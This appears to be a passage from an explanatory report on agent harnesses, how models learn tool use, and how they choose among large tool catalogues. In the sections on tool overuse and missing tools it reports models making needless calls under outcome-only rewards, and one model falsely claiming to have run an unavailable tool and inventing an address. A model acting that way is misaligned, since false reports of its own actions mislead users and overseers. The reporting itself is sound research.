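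The harness mattered more with weaker models. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports from the test's public leaderboard that OpenHands scored 13.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points higher with a stronger model. Bechard and colleagues found a similar pattern on office tasks when they added a separate planning agent. It raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 72.7% to 74.8%, at 43% higher cost, and left Opus 4.6's almost unchanged.

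In some recent tests, models have scored higher with a plain harness than with their makers' own. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7 on research tasks and measured 68.3% with mini-SWE-agent, a plain harness, against 62.2% with Anthropic's Claude Code. Upgrading to that model had added 11.5 points in mini-SWE-agent and 6.1 in Claude Code. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a test of engineering work on the software that runs AI models, compared mini-SWE-agent with the harnesses that OpenAI and Anthropic make for their own models. Over three runs each, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 finished sooner in their makers' harnesses but scored lower on average and cost more.

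For familiar coding tasks, the choice of harness may now matter most for cost. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found that changing the harness affected the cost of downloadable models more than their accuracy. However, the best systems solve over 99% of their test, which leaves little room for a better harness to raise scores.

Results differ on more open-ended work. Hu and colleagues ran ten downloadable models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a full commercial-grade harness. When the task was to fix a reported problem, OpenCode's advantage was smaller for stronger models. When the task was to build a whole program or complete a real job with existing code, stronger models gained more from OpenCode, apparently because only they could handle its added complexity. Perhaps elaborate harnesses become less useful for each kind of task as models master it, but remain useful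 for tasks that are still hard.

Hu and colleagues added features to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to see which helped it build whole programs. Dedicated tools for reading and editing files gave steady gains, as did helper agents with a specific job, such as reviewing the finished work. General-purpose helpers and automatic shortening of the agent's history sometimes made results worse. With all the features together, Qwen3.7-Max gained 7.4 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 6.2.

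*Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests that a few basic parts bring most of the gain, and that further work improves safety and ease of use more than the share of tasks completed. The paper presents this as an intuition and does not measure it.

An older experiment, *ReCreate* (2026), is weaker evidence for harness design than it appears. It compared five harnesses, all using GPT-4o, on 300 software problems. The best harness solved 147, but 184 problems were solved by at least one harness and only 52 by all five. The different designs may explain some of that spread. But a model's answers vary from run to run, so five attempts with a single harness would also solve more problems in total than the best attempt alone.

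### Harnesses that agents improve

If the best harness depends on both the model and the task, writing each one by hand becomes laborious in the same way as writing scripts. Several groups now have models write the harnesses. In *Object-Oriented Harness*, Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) left the model that performs the tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash, unchanged and had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite the code around it. Opus read records of earlier attempts, edited the harness for one group of similar tasks and tested the edit on that group. An edit was kept only if the score rose. After up to 40 rounds, the researchers froze the code and tried it on new tasks. For each new task, Claude Sonnet 5 looked at an attempt made with the original harness, then either accepted the result or chose a specialised version for another try.

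On a test of business workflows, the average partial-credit score rose from 61.6% to 77.4%, and the share of tasks fully completed rose from 25% to 37%. On a test that requires several tools per task, full completion rose from 31% to 37%. Extra attempts with the original harness did not improve the business results, so retrying alone does not explain that gain. Two earlier methods, which evolve a single harness for all tasks, raised partial credit by less than three points. Most of the benefit seems to come from fitting the structure to the kind of task, which is also why companies write workflows by hand.

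These gains depend on using two further models to write and choose the harnesses, and on running many tasks twice. In Agentic Harness Engineering, one of the two earlier methods, an automatically added memory improved results on hard tasks but worsened them on easy ones. *Harness Engineering* reports that this method started from a harness with only a command line and reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The hand-written mini-SWE-agent scores about 74%, although the two figures may come from different models.

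Bechard and colleagues tried the simpler approach of letting the terminal agent keep notes for later tasks. It wrote 38 files across the three platforms, mostly about pitfalls, such as an ERPNext setting that does the opposite of what its name suggests. On ServiceNow, the notes cut the cost per task from $0.78 to $0.44 and raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points. On GitLab, whose API the model had already learned well, the agent wrote only two files and saved no money. The agent went through the tasks only once, in a fixed order, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

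Official documentation was less useful than the agent's own notes, which recorded what had gone wrong. Access to ServiceNow's manuals lowered Sonnet's success rate on that platform from 73.6% to 67.3%, because the agent spent many of its calls reading pages meant for people who use the website. Such notes are more likely than an added planner to remain useful after a change of model, since any new model will encounter the same misleading setting, but they will need correcting when the platform changes.

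## How do models learn to use tools?

An agent can get better at using a platform by keeping notes on its pitfalls, without any change to the model. But the ability to write a tool call, and to judge when one would help, comes from training. Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in huge amounts of text. Ordinary text contains few tool calls, so developers need other sources of examples. In 2023 researchers had a model insert calls into web pages and kept the useful ones. Others recorded a strong model using tools and trained a weaker one to copy it. Developers have since turned to having models attempt tasks in simulated software, with training that reinforces whatever succeeds.

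### Keeping the calls that help

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on examples that the model had largely generated itself. They showed it a few hand-written calls to each tool and had it insert candidate calls into web text. After running every call, they kept only those whose results made the text that followed easier to predict. They then fine-tuned the model on the text with those calls included.

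The filter relies on the model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next. For a call at position i in a text of n tokens, the loss is:

```
L_i(z) = − sum, for j from i to n, of  w_(j−i) × ln p(x_j | z, x_1 ... x_(j−1))
```

Here x_j is the j-th token, p is the probability the model gives it, and z is whatever the researchers put in front of the text. The weights w add up to 1 and fall to zero after five tokens, so a call has to help with the words right after it. The filter keeps the call if:

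```
L_i⁻ − L_i⁺ ≥ τ_f
```

L_i⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result. L_i⁻ is the lower of the loss with nothing added and the loss with the call but not its result. A call therefore can't pass just because writing out the question helps the model. τ_f is a threshold the researchers set for each tool.

One of their examples is the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", where the model calls a calculator to divide 400 by 1,400 just before the percentage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "29" a probability of 5% with nothing added, 6% with the call alone and 90% with the result, and that the later tokens are equally likely in all three cases. The first token has a weight of 1/3, so:

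```
L_i⁻ − L_i⁺ = 1/3 × (ln 0.90 − ln 0.06) = 0.90
```

The call passes a threshold of 0.5 but fails one of 1.0. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 cut the number of texts with calculator calls from 3,680 to 994, although the model had processed more than a million documents. The filter also made mistakes. It gave a score of 0.92 to a search for "Fast train success", which was inserted into an advertisement and returned text about an old rock single, but only 0.33 to a sensible date lookup on a page about an Easter egg hunt.

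The resulting model, Toolformer, did better than GPT-J on most tests and sometimes better than GPT-3, which has about 25 times as many parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls switched off | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (ASDiv) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Missing facts (T-REx) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
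| Date calculations (Dateset) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

Toolformer decided when to call tools less independently than these scores suggest, because much of the decision depended on a setting the researchers chose. In the tests, it started a call whenever the marker that opens a call was among its ten most likely next tokens. On one question set, WebQuestions, it called a tool for every question under this rule and scored 26.3%. Under the usual rule, which takes only the most likely token, it called a tool for 8.5% of the questions and scored 19.3%, barely above the 18.9% it reached with calls switched off.

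Toolformer had only five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system. It could make only one call per question. The researchers generated each training call separately, so its training data had no examples of one call using the result of another. Toolformer couldn't have answered the manager's travel-budget question, which requires looking up the employees' IDs before their expenses. It also couldn't refine a search that returned nothing useful.

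### Copying recorded solutions

To teach models to chain calls, researchers needed records of whole tasks. For *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected 16,464 APIs from RapidAPI, a marketplace for online services. They had ChatGPT invent requests that needed those APIs, then search for a sequence of real calls that answered each request. Step-by-step attempts often failed after one bad call, so the researchers let ChatGPT abandon a failing path and return to an earlier step. They kept 126,486 successful solutions and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2 to imitate them.

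Their tests covered tools that were not in the model's training data, so the results are more relevant to the case against scripts than Toolformer's. The table shows success rates on requests that need a single tool, with ChatGPT, the model's teacher, for comparison.

| Test requests | Trained LLaMA | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| New requests for tools used in training | 57.0% | 54.5% |
| New tools from a familiar category | 61.0% | 65.0% |
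| New tools from a new category | 62.0% | 60.5% |

The trained model did no worse on new tools than on those it had seen in training. On requests that needed several tools from one category, it succeeded 77% of the time whether or not the category was new. Two other LLaMA models trained for conversation solved none of the requests, so general chat training did not produce this ability.

These figures depend partly on how the researchers ran the tests. ChatGPT judged whether an attempt had succeeded, and it agreed with human judges 87% of the time. The trained model could back out of a failing path, as its teacher had. Without that option, its average success rate across all the tests fell from 66.7% to 29.0%. The researchers gave each model the tools that the request needed, but the trained model did about as well, averaging 67.3%, when a retriever picked five tools from the full collection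 instead. A retriever is a search component that ranks tools by how well their descriptions match a request.

In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a model for a narrower task, writing the single call that loads a suitable machine-learning model from an online library. They wrote 18 examples by hand, had GPT-4 generate about ten requests for each of 1,645 APIs, and fine-tuned another small LLaMA on the resulting data. Without documentation to consult, this model, also called Gorilla, made up an API in 5% to 11% of its answers, depending on the library, compared with 37% to 79% for GPT-4.

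Patil and colleagues kept the test requests out of Gorilla's training data but did not hold out any APIs, so the model had probably seen nearly every API in training. Their experiment is more useful as evidence about memory. They trained one version on requests alone and another on requests with the right API's documentation. On the TensorFlow Hub library, the version trained without documentation scored 83.8% from memory and 82.9% when given the right documentation. The version trained with documentation scored 94.2% with the right documentation and zero without any.

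One version of the model had memorised a library, while the other had learned to read a tool's description and write a matching call. Only the second skill helps when a tool changes. Patil and colleagues give examples of the documentation-trained model switching to a newer component or a different source after they edited the documentation, but they did not test this systematically. They also found that GPT-3.5, which had no training on these APIs, scored 95.0% on the same library when given the right page. A capable general model could already read documentation, and training brought a small model up to its level.

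A model can learn to use tools by imitating its own successful runs, without a stronger teacher. In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025) had an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answer trivia and arithmetic questions with tools available, then trained it on the runs that ended in a correct answer. Its results improved by 3.7% on a set of questions about obscure subjects, which they had not used in training, but were mixed on three other sets. Tools seemed to help mainly when the model lacked the knowledge to answer by itself. Because the researchers checked only the final answer, they could keep a run in which the model made a pointless search and then answered from memory.

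### Practice and reward

Reinforcement learning also has the model make its own attempts, but it learns from the failures as well as the successes. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. In the form that Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, give, attempt i receives a reward r_i from the checker and then an advantage:

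```
A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards
```

Suppose the task is to say whether employee emp_123 exceeded the Q3 travel limit. This takes three calls, to fetch the employee's job level, the expenses and the limit. The model makes four attempts, and the checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last two columns show the effect of also deducting 0.05 for every call beyond three.

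| Attempt | Reward for result only | Advantage | Reward with deduction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, 3 calls | 1 | +1.00 | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| Right answer, 11 calls | 1 | +1.00 | 0.6 | +0.47 |
| Wrong answer, looked up Q2 expenses | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.94 |
| Wrong answer, never fetched the limit | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.94 |

Training then makes every token in the first two attempts more likely and every token in the last two less likely. The updates are small, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Practice tasks therefore have to be ones the model solves only some of the time.

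Nobody had to write down the correct sequence of calls. An attempt that fetched the limit first would earn the same reward as one that fetched the expenses first. But if the reward depends only on the result, the attempt with eight useless calls earns as much as the efficient one, and training reinforces those calls too. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) suggests that this kind of reward may explain a pattern in models that use tools to examine images. The tools raised average accuracy, but the gain came from a minority of runs, and in many of the others the model did not use what the tool returned.

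One remedy is a more detailed reward. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) summarizes recent designs in one formula, which adds points for a correct answer, a valid format, successful calls on tasks that need a tool, and useful evidence gained, then subtracts a penalty for calls above a set number. Someone has to choose a weight for each term. If the penalty in the table were 0.2 per call, the correct answer with 11 calls would score −0.6, worse than either wrong answer.

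Scoring only results also treats the two failures alike, although the attempt that looked up the wrong quarter was much closer to correct. Some researchers therefore score the calls themselves, usually against a reference call. *MATCH* (2026) compares three such methods. Tool-N1 gives each call full credit or none. ToolRL adds up separate points for the tool's name, the argument names and the argument values, so a call to `get_expenses` with "Q2" in place of "Q3" loses credit only for that value. Tool-Zero changes how strict the scoring is as training proceeds.

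Partial credit is most useful early in training, when every attempt fails and a reward based only on the result would always be zero. But scoring against a reference call favours one route, and Luo and colleagues point out that most tool tasks have no single correct solution, because tools overlap and each has several uses. A model trained to match reference calls too closely learns something like a script. For long tasks with a reliable checker, it makes more sense to reward the result and add a modest penalty for waste.

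The same methods can train a model that only selects tools, or an orchestrator that hands parts of a task to other models.

### Thousands of practice worlds

A model trained by reinforcement learning needs an environment to practise in. It may make many attempts at each of thousands of tasks, and no company would let it place real orders or edit real expense records while it learns. Public services are also unreliable. Researchers found that fewer than half of the calls to the services in Qin and colleagues' collection still worked a year later. A language model can imitate a service's replies, but it may invent data or contradict itself from one call to the next.

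Developers have responded by building simulated software on a large scale. Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on its Kimi K2 model describes a collection of more than 3,000 real MCP tools and over 20,000 synthetic ones. Models played the users and simulated the tools' outputs. Another model checked each run against the task's requirements, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 only on the runs that passed. Like ToolLLM's model, Kimi K2 learned by imitation at this stage, but from a wider range of tools and with a stricter filter. Moonshot then added reinforcement learning.

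DeepSeek automated more of the work for its V3.2 model, according to its 2025 report. An agent built each practice environment by filling a database, writing tools to read it, and proposing a task and a program to check the answer. The agent then made the task harder in stages. DeepSeek looked for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as planning a trip under many constraints on price and location. After discarding tasks that the model never solved, DeepSeek had 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. Including coding and web-search tasks, it trained the model on about 85,000 prompts.

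*EnvFactory* (2026) describes software that explores real online resources, works out which tools depend on the results of others, and builds practice environments that keep track of changes, so that an order placed in one call appears in the next. The paper reports better results than rival methods with significantly fewer environments and examples. If that holds more widely, the quality of practice environments matters as much as their number.

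### A general skill or familiar tools?

The argument against scripts depends on models being able to use tools they were not trained on. If a model could use only the tools it had practised with, developers would still have to foresee every tool it might need, and they would have to train the model on each one instead of writing a script for it.

There is fairly good evidence that some of the skill is general. Qin and colleagues also tested their model on Gorilla's machine-learning APIs, which it had never seen. Given the right documentation, it wrote a correct call 86% to 89% of the time, compared with 89% to 94% for Gorilla, which had trained on those APIs with documentation. The small models in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' experiment also performed well when a tool's fields were renamed.

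*MATCH*, however, says that models trained purely by imitation generalise poorly to unseen tools and unfamiliar arguments. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can learn to read one style of documentation and still struggle with another. The new tools in Qin and colleagues' main tests came from the same marketplace as the old ones and had documentation in the same format. A lenient judge may also have passed some flawed answers.

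DeepSeek tested this more directly by taking a version of V3.2 that had so far learned only by imitation and training it with reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks alone. The model improved substantially on three tests of tool use that were not part of this training. When DeepSeek instead limited the training to coding and web search, scores on those three tests did not improve. Skill with a few kinds of tool evidently doesn't transfer to all the others by itself, and variety in the training seems to be what makes the skill general.

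Some knowledge remains specific to each tool. Practice with other tools could not prepare a model for the misleading ERPNext setting that Bechard and colleagues' agent recorded in its notes. A model can read the description of a tool it has never seen and make a reasonable first call, which a script can't do, but it has to learn undocumented behaviour by trial and error or from somebody's notes.

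### Calls nobody needed

Training can also teach models unwanted habits, such as calling tools they don't need. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models grade-school arithmetic problems, first without tools and then with optional tools. They counted a problem as easy for a model if the model solved it at least half the time without tools. The four models that had learned tool use through reinforcement learning averaged 1.42 tool calls per easy problem, compared with 0.86 for general-purpose downloadable models and 0.53 for leading commercial ones.

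The unnecessary calls seemed to reduce accuracy as well as waste money. With tools, the commercial models' average accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on easy problems and rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on hard ones. Luck may explain part of both changes, because the researchers sorted the problems by the same scores they used as the baseline. A problem that a model had solved by luck counted as easy, and the model would tend to do worse on it the second time. Luck is unlikely to explain the largest drops, such as one small Llama model's fall from 88.6% to 39.4%.

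Models were also poor at deciding when to use tools. Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model, averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools, but often made none on problems it almost always got wrong.

Zeng and colleagues trace much of the excess in tool calls to rewards that depend only on the final answer. Under such rewards, the number of calls kept growing during training. Adding a reward for efficiency cut calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model, with no loss of accuracy. They also trained a model on pairs of correct answers to prefer the one with fewer calls, which cut tool use by 82.8% and slightly improved accuracy. Overuse therefore looks like a fault in the reward that developers can correct.

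### Tools that don't exist

A stranger side effect is that a model may act as if it has a tool that it doesn't. Yin and colleagues built a test around 296 tools that they deliberately withheld from the model. In one part, the model has no tools, and the user asks for one by name, as in "Please use the get_restaurant_address tool". A good answer says that the tool is unavailable. Qwen2.5-7B, before any extra training, claimed to have run the tool and gave the restaurant's address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

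That model failed in this way, or by making up an answer directly, on 34.8% of the requests. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that combined written-out reasoning with tool calls. Its score on those tasks rose, but so did its failure rate on the missing-tool test, to 90.2%. In the other part of the test, where the model had one irrelevant tool, the rate rose from 54.7% to 100%. Training on arithmetic problems without tools also led to more made-up output.

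In an early version of the paper, Yin and colleagues attributed the higher failure rate to reinforcement learning in general. They now link it mainly to reasoning, because in a comparison added to the revised version, the same kind of training without written-out reasoning raised the rate only to 41.4%. The training tasks may also have contributed. Every task in both training sets had an answer, so a model was never rewarded for saying that it couldn't help.

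The effect is much weaker in large models. The table compares models with their reasoning versions on requests for a missing tool.

| Model | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 3.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek, 671 billion (V3 and R1) | 10.8% | 17.6% |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion | 1.0% | 4.4% |

The rates rose in every pair, but those for large models in 2025 were far below 90%. The versions in each pair may also differ in more than their reasoning, so this table is weaker evidence about the cause than the experiment on the small model. A request that names a missing tool is also an unusual prompt, because it implies that the tool exists.

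Yin and colleagues had little success repairing their small model. Telling the model not to use tools outside the list lowered the rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training it to prefer honest refusals lowered the rate to 55.8%, but also reduced its average reward on ordinary tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. They conclude that making a model more reliable also makes it less capable.

Other work suggests that the trade-off is avoidable, at least for requests less likely to provoke invented calls. *ToolRLA* (2026) combined reinforcement learning with three safeguards. The model saw the full list of valid tools at every step, the harness answered any invented tool name with an error and the list of real ones, and about 5% of the examples used for imitation showed a model recovering from such an error. Invented calls fell from about 8% after imitation to under 1% after reinforcement learning. This shows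 that reinforcement learning need not make invention worse, though the figure doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the safeguards.

A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes a similar dispute over whether training makes models invent facts in general. Some of the studies it covers found that models invent less after imitation training followed by reinforcement learning, while either stage alone tends to make them invent more. Yin and colleagues' small model had general instruction training before reinforcement learning but, as far as their account shows, had seen no examples of declining a tool request.

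Coding agents still hallucinate tool calls, meaning they make calls that do not fit their actual environment. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 coding-agent runs and found at least one such call in 43.9% of them. These calls occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones, so agents often recover from them. The study did not test whether training had caused the calls.

### Where the hand work goes

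People now write very little of the training material by hand. Schick and colleagues needed a handful of examples per tool, Patil and colleagues needed 18 in total, and Qin and colleagues used 48 to seed nearly 200,000 requests. DeepSeek's agent even writes the tools and the checking programs. People still design the process that generates this material, decide what counts as success, and set the weights in the reward.

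Effort spent writing checkers achieves more than the same effort spent writing scripts, because a script fixes one way to do a task, while a checker accepts any way that reaches the right result, including ones its author never thought of. If the model practices on varied enough tasks, what it learns also carries over to tasks that have no checker.

A model can also learn a script's mistakes. Suppose a company trains a model on its travel-budget question and, to save effort, uses the old script's output as the answer key. The script doesn't convert euros, so an attempt that converts them correctly and reports the overspending employee scores zero, while an attempt that ignores the currency scores one. Training would then teach the model to ignore currencies, perhaps in other financial tasks as well. The script is easy to correct, but correcting the model means fixing the checker and retraining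 it.

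## How can a model choose among thousands of tools?

A model that has learned to read tool descriptions can use a tool it has never seen before, but the harness first has to show it the description. The simplest harness shows the model every description. Anthropic describes an agent connected to five MCP servers, where the descriptions of GitHub's 35 tools take up about 26,000 tokens and those of Slack's 11 tools about 21,000. Three smaller servers bring the total to 58 tools and about 55,000 tokens, all of which the model receives before the user asks for anything. Jira, a program for tracking work, would add another 17,000. Anthropic has seen descriptions reach 134,000 tokens in its own systems.

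That averages about 950 tokens per tool. At that rate, describing 1,000 tools would take nearly a million tokens, about the most that a model like GPT-4.1 can accept at once. Describing the 16,464 APIs in Qin and colleagues' collection would take more than 15 million. Shorter descriptions would help, but the model would still have to tell similar tools apart.

### Size or similarity?

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, measured how accuracy changes as the list grows. The items were skills, which are named sets of instructions that a model selects by description, much as it selects tools. Li wrote 200 artificial skills and asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to name the one that fitted each request. Both models were right more than 90% of the time with 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. This formula fits the results closely:

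```
accuracy(N) = a / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)
```

N is the number of skills, a is the accuracy with a short list (about 97%), and γ sets how steeply accuracy falls. κ is the list size at which accuracy drops to a/2. κ was about 84 for GPT-4o and 92 for GPT-4o mini.

Accuracy on the fitted curve declines smoothly and is about 70% at 50 skills, so a developer who stopped at 80 would already have lost much of it. Li describes a more abrupt change, calling κ a capacity threshold and comparing it to the limits of human working memory, with accuracy holding steady up to a critical size and then dropping sharply.

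The threshold also depends on how similar the skills are. In another experiment, Li gave the models 20 clearly different skills, and they made no mistakes. When half of the 20 were close competitors of the other half, such as "compute average" beside "calculate sum", accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. With ten skills and two competitors for each, GPT-4o scored 70% and GPT-4o mini 37%.

Similarity may explain much of the decline in the first experiment too. The 200 skills came from 40 categories of five, so the longest list contained four similar skills for every skill. A model that always found the right category and then guessed within it would score 20%, which is about what both models scored. The amount of text seems to matter less, since adding instructions of up to about 300 tokens per skill made no clear difference.

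Results on a different catalogue confirm that there is no universal limit near 90. In *JTPRO*, Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested models at Oracle on requests from a public dataset, adding tools to lengthen the list. The table shows how often each model chose the right tool.

| Model | 536 tools | 1,036 tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.8% | 61.1% |
| o3-mini | 70.8% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5 | 73.0% | 67.7% |

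Li's formula predicts that GPT-4o mini would be right less than 2% of the time with 1,036 tools, but it was right 61% of the time. The test had only 121 requests, so GPT-5's drop in accuracy amounts to about six of them. Doubling the catalogue lowered accuracy only modestly, but even with the shorter list, GPT-5 chose wrongly more than a quarter of the time.

Grouping similar items can help. Li had the models choose a group first and then one of the three similar skills in it. With 60 to 120 skills, this raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from about 45% to 84% and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. However, somebody has to create the groups, and choosing the wrong group rules out the right skill.

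### Matching words and meanings

A retriever passes the model only the tools that best match the request. The standard word-matching method, BM25, gives a tool points for each word its description shares with the request, and more points for rarer words. In a set of 1,000 tools, a simple measure of a word's rarity is ln(1,000/n), where n is the number of descriptions that contain the word. If "get" appears in 800 descriptions and "expenses" in four, their weights are 0.22 and 5.5. BM25 also adjusts for repeated words and long descriptions. It needs no training, so it works on a new tool immediately. But it may miss `get_expenses` when a request asks "what the team spent on flights", because the request and the tool's description may share no useful word.

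Embedding search can find matches of this kind. A trained model called the encoder turns each tool description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The retriever computes the embeddings for the catalogue once. For each request, it computes the request's embedding and ranks the tools by how close their embeddings are to it.

*ToolWeaver* (Fang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on nearly 47,000 tools from ToolBench, the test built on Qin and colleagues' collection. The table shows how often each method ranked a correct tool first.

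| Retriever | Requests for one tool | Several tools, one category | Several tools, different categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | 26.9% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| General embeddings | 50.5% | 46.0% | 18.0% |
| Embeddings trained on these tools | 75.9% | 63.0% | 28.0% |

An earlier study measured 52% for the trained retriever on the hardest requests, so that figure is uncertain. All three methods did much worse when a request needed tools from different categories. One reason may be that a retriever compares each description with the whole request. If someone asks for a flight and a hotel, the words about the hotel interfere with the search for a flight. A ranking also doesn't show how many of the tools the request needs.

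When a retriever passes more candidate tools to the model, the right one is more likely to be among them, but the model also has more wrong ones to reject. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026) warn in *The 99% Success Paradox* that a retriever can look excellent on a small catalogue while doing no better than chance. Suppose that ten of 60 tools are relevant to a request and the retriever returns 20. Twenty tools drawn at random would include at least one relevant tool 99% of the time, so a developer who counts that as success can't distinguish a good retriever from random selection.

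### A token for every tool

Another approach trains the model to name tools from memory, without a retriever. ToolGen (2024) adds one token to the model's vocabulary for each tool. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to produce the right token for a request, as it would a word. In Fang and colleagues' tests, ToolGen's first choice was correct for 88.5% of requests that needed one tool and 81.0% of those that needed tools from different categories.

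Adding tokens for tools can make a model much worse at predicting ordinary text. ToolGen had to add almost 47,000 tokens to Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary was about 128,000. Fang and colleagues found that this raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6.3 to 104.5. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and a value of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

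Fang and colleagues' ToolWeaver gives each tool a short sequence of codes. With L positions in the sequence and K codes for each position, it can label up to K^L tools using L × K new tokens. For example, two positions with 217 codes each could label 47,089 tools using 434 new tokens. ToolWeaver gives related codes to tools that do similar things or that often appear together in recorded solutions. A weather tool and an air-quality tool might share their first code, so training on one also teaches the model something about the other.

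ToolWeaver's first choice was correct for 91.2% of the one-tool requests and 88.0% of the hardest requests. When agents had to complete the whole task, ToolWeaver succeeded on 52.2% of the hardest requests, compared with 36.3% for ToolGen, but the two performed about equally on easier ones. Perplexity still rose to 25.4, four times its original value, although fine-tuning, rather than the new tokens, may have caused some of the increase.

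With either system, the developer has to give each new tool a code and train the model on it. Tool tokens therefore suit a large catalogue that seldom changes. They are a poor fit for public MCP servers. Liu and colleagues found that many of these servers stop working within months.

### Search on demand

An agent can also find tools by calling a search tool. In Anthropic's version, released in late 2025, the developer supplies the whole catalogue but marks most tools to be loaded later. At first, the model sees the search tool, whose description takes about 500 tokens, and any tools the developer has chosen to load from the start. If it needs to use GitHub, for example, it searches for "github", and the system adds the descriptions of the matching tools to its input. The agent writes its own queries and can search again as the task changes, unlike a retriever that runs once at the start.

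In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this cut the tokens used before any work began from about 77,000 to 8,700. In the company's internal tests on large catalogues, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 gained much less, probably because it was already better at picking from the full list. Anthropic doesn't describe the tasks, so outsiders can't check how typical they are.

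Each search for a tool adds a delay, so Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools always loaded and sees little benefit in search when there are fewer than ten tools. Its built-in searches match words or text patterns in tool names and descriptions, so a tool whose description mentions customer orders, dates and totals is easier to find than one described as "Execute order query". Developers can use embeddings for the search instead.

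### Training a small model to choose

An agent has to select tools for almost every request, so using a large model for this is expensive. Zhou, Magesh and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University tried training a small model instead. *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (October 2026) describes their three-stage procedure.

1. **Plan.** The model splits the request into substeps, each a short description of one thing to do.
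2. **Retrieve.** For each substep, BM25 scores every tool in the catalogue. The software drops tools that score 3 or less and keeps at most 15 of the rest.
3. **Select.** The model reads the descriptions of those candidates and picks one tool for the substep.

The answer consists of all the tools picked. The model reads at most 15 tool descriptions at a time, however large the catalogue is.

Zhou and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate examples written by Llama-4-Maverick, a Meta model with 402 billion parameters. They then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. They trained planning and selection separately, with a reward for each.

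The planning reward depends on what the retriever finds when it searches for each substep. A substep counts as matched if its results include a needed tool that no earlier substep has already claimed. If the request needs N tools, the reward is:

```
precision   = matched substeps / all substeps
recall      = (1/N) × sum of 1/rank for each matched tool
plan reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
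```

A tool's rank is its position in the search results. The example request, "Book a flight from San Francisco to New York and find a hotel there", needs two tools. The search results here are invented.

| Plan | Precision | Recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight tool ranked 1st, hotel tool 2nd, and a needless substep about the weather | 2/3 | 3/4 | 0.71 |
| The same plan without the weather | 1 | 3/4 | 0.86 |
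| Hotel substep reworded so that its tool also ranks 1st | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| A single substep that finds only the flight tool, ranked 1st | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |

The model thus learns to cover the whole request without padding the plan, and to word each substep so that the retriever finds the right tool. Nobody has to judge the wording. The selection reward is simpler:

```
select reward = 1 if the model picks exactly the needed tool, otherwise 0
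```

The test had 2,124 requests and a catalogue of 1,419 tools. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every needed tool and no others.

| Model and method | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after imitation | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B after imitation and reinforcement learning | 41.5% |
| Llama-4-Maverick, same three stages | 10.1% |
| Llama-4-Maverick, a plan and then repeated searches for each substep | 28.4% |
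| Llama-4-Maverick, free searching without a plan | 30.6% |

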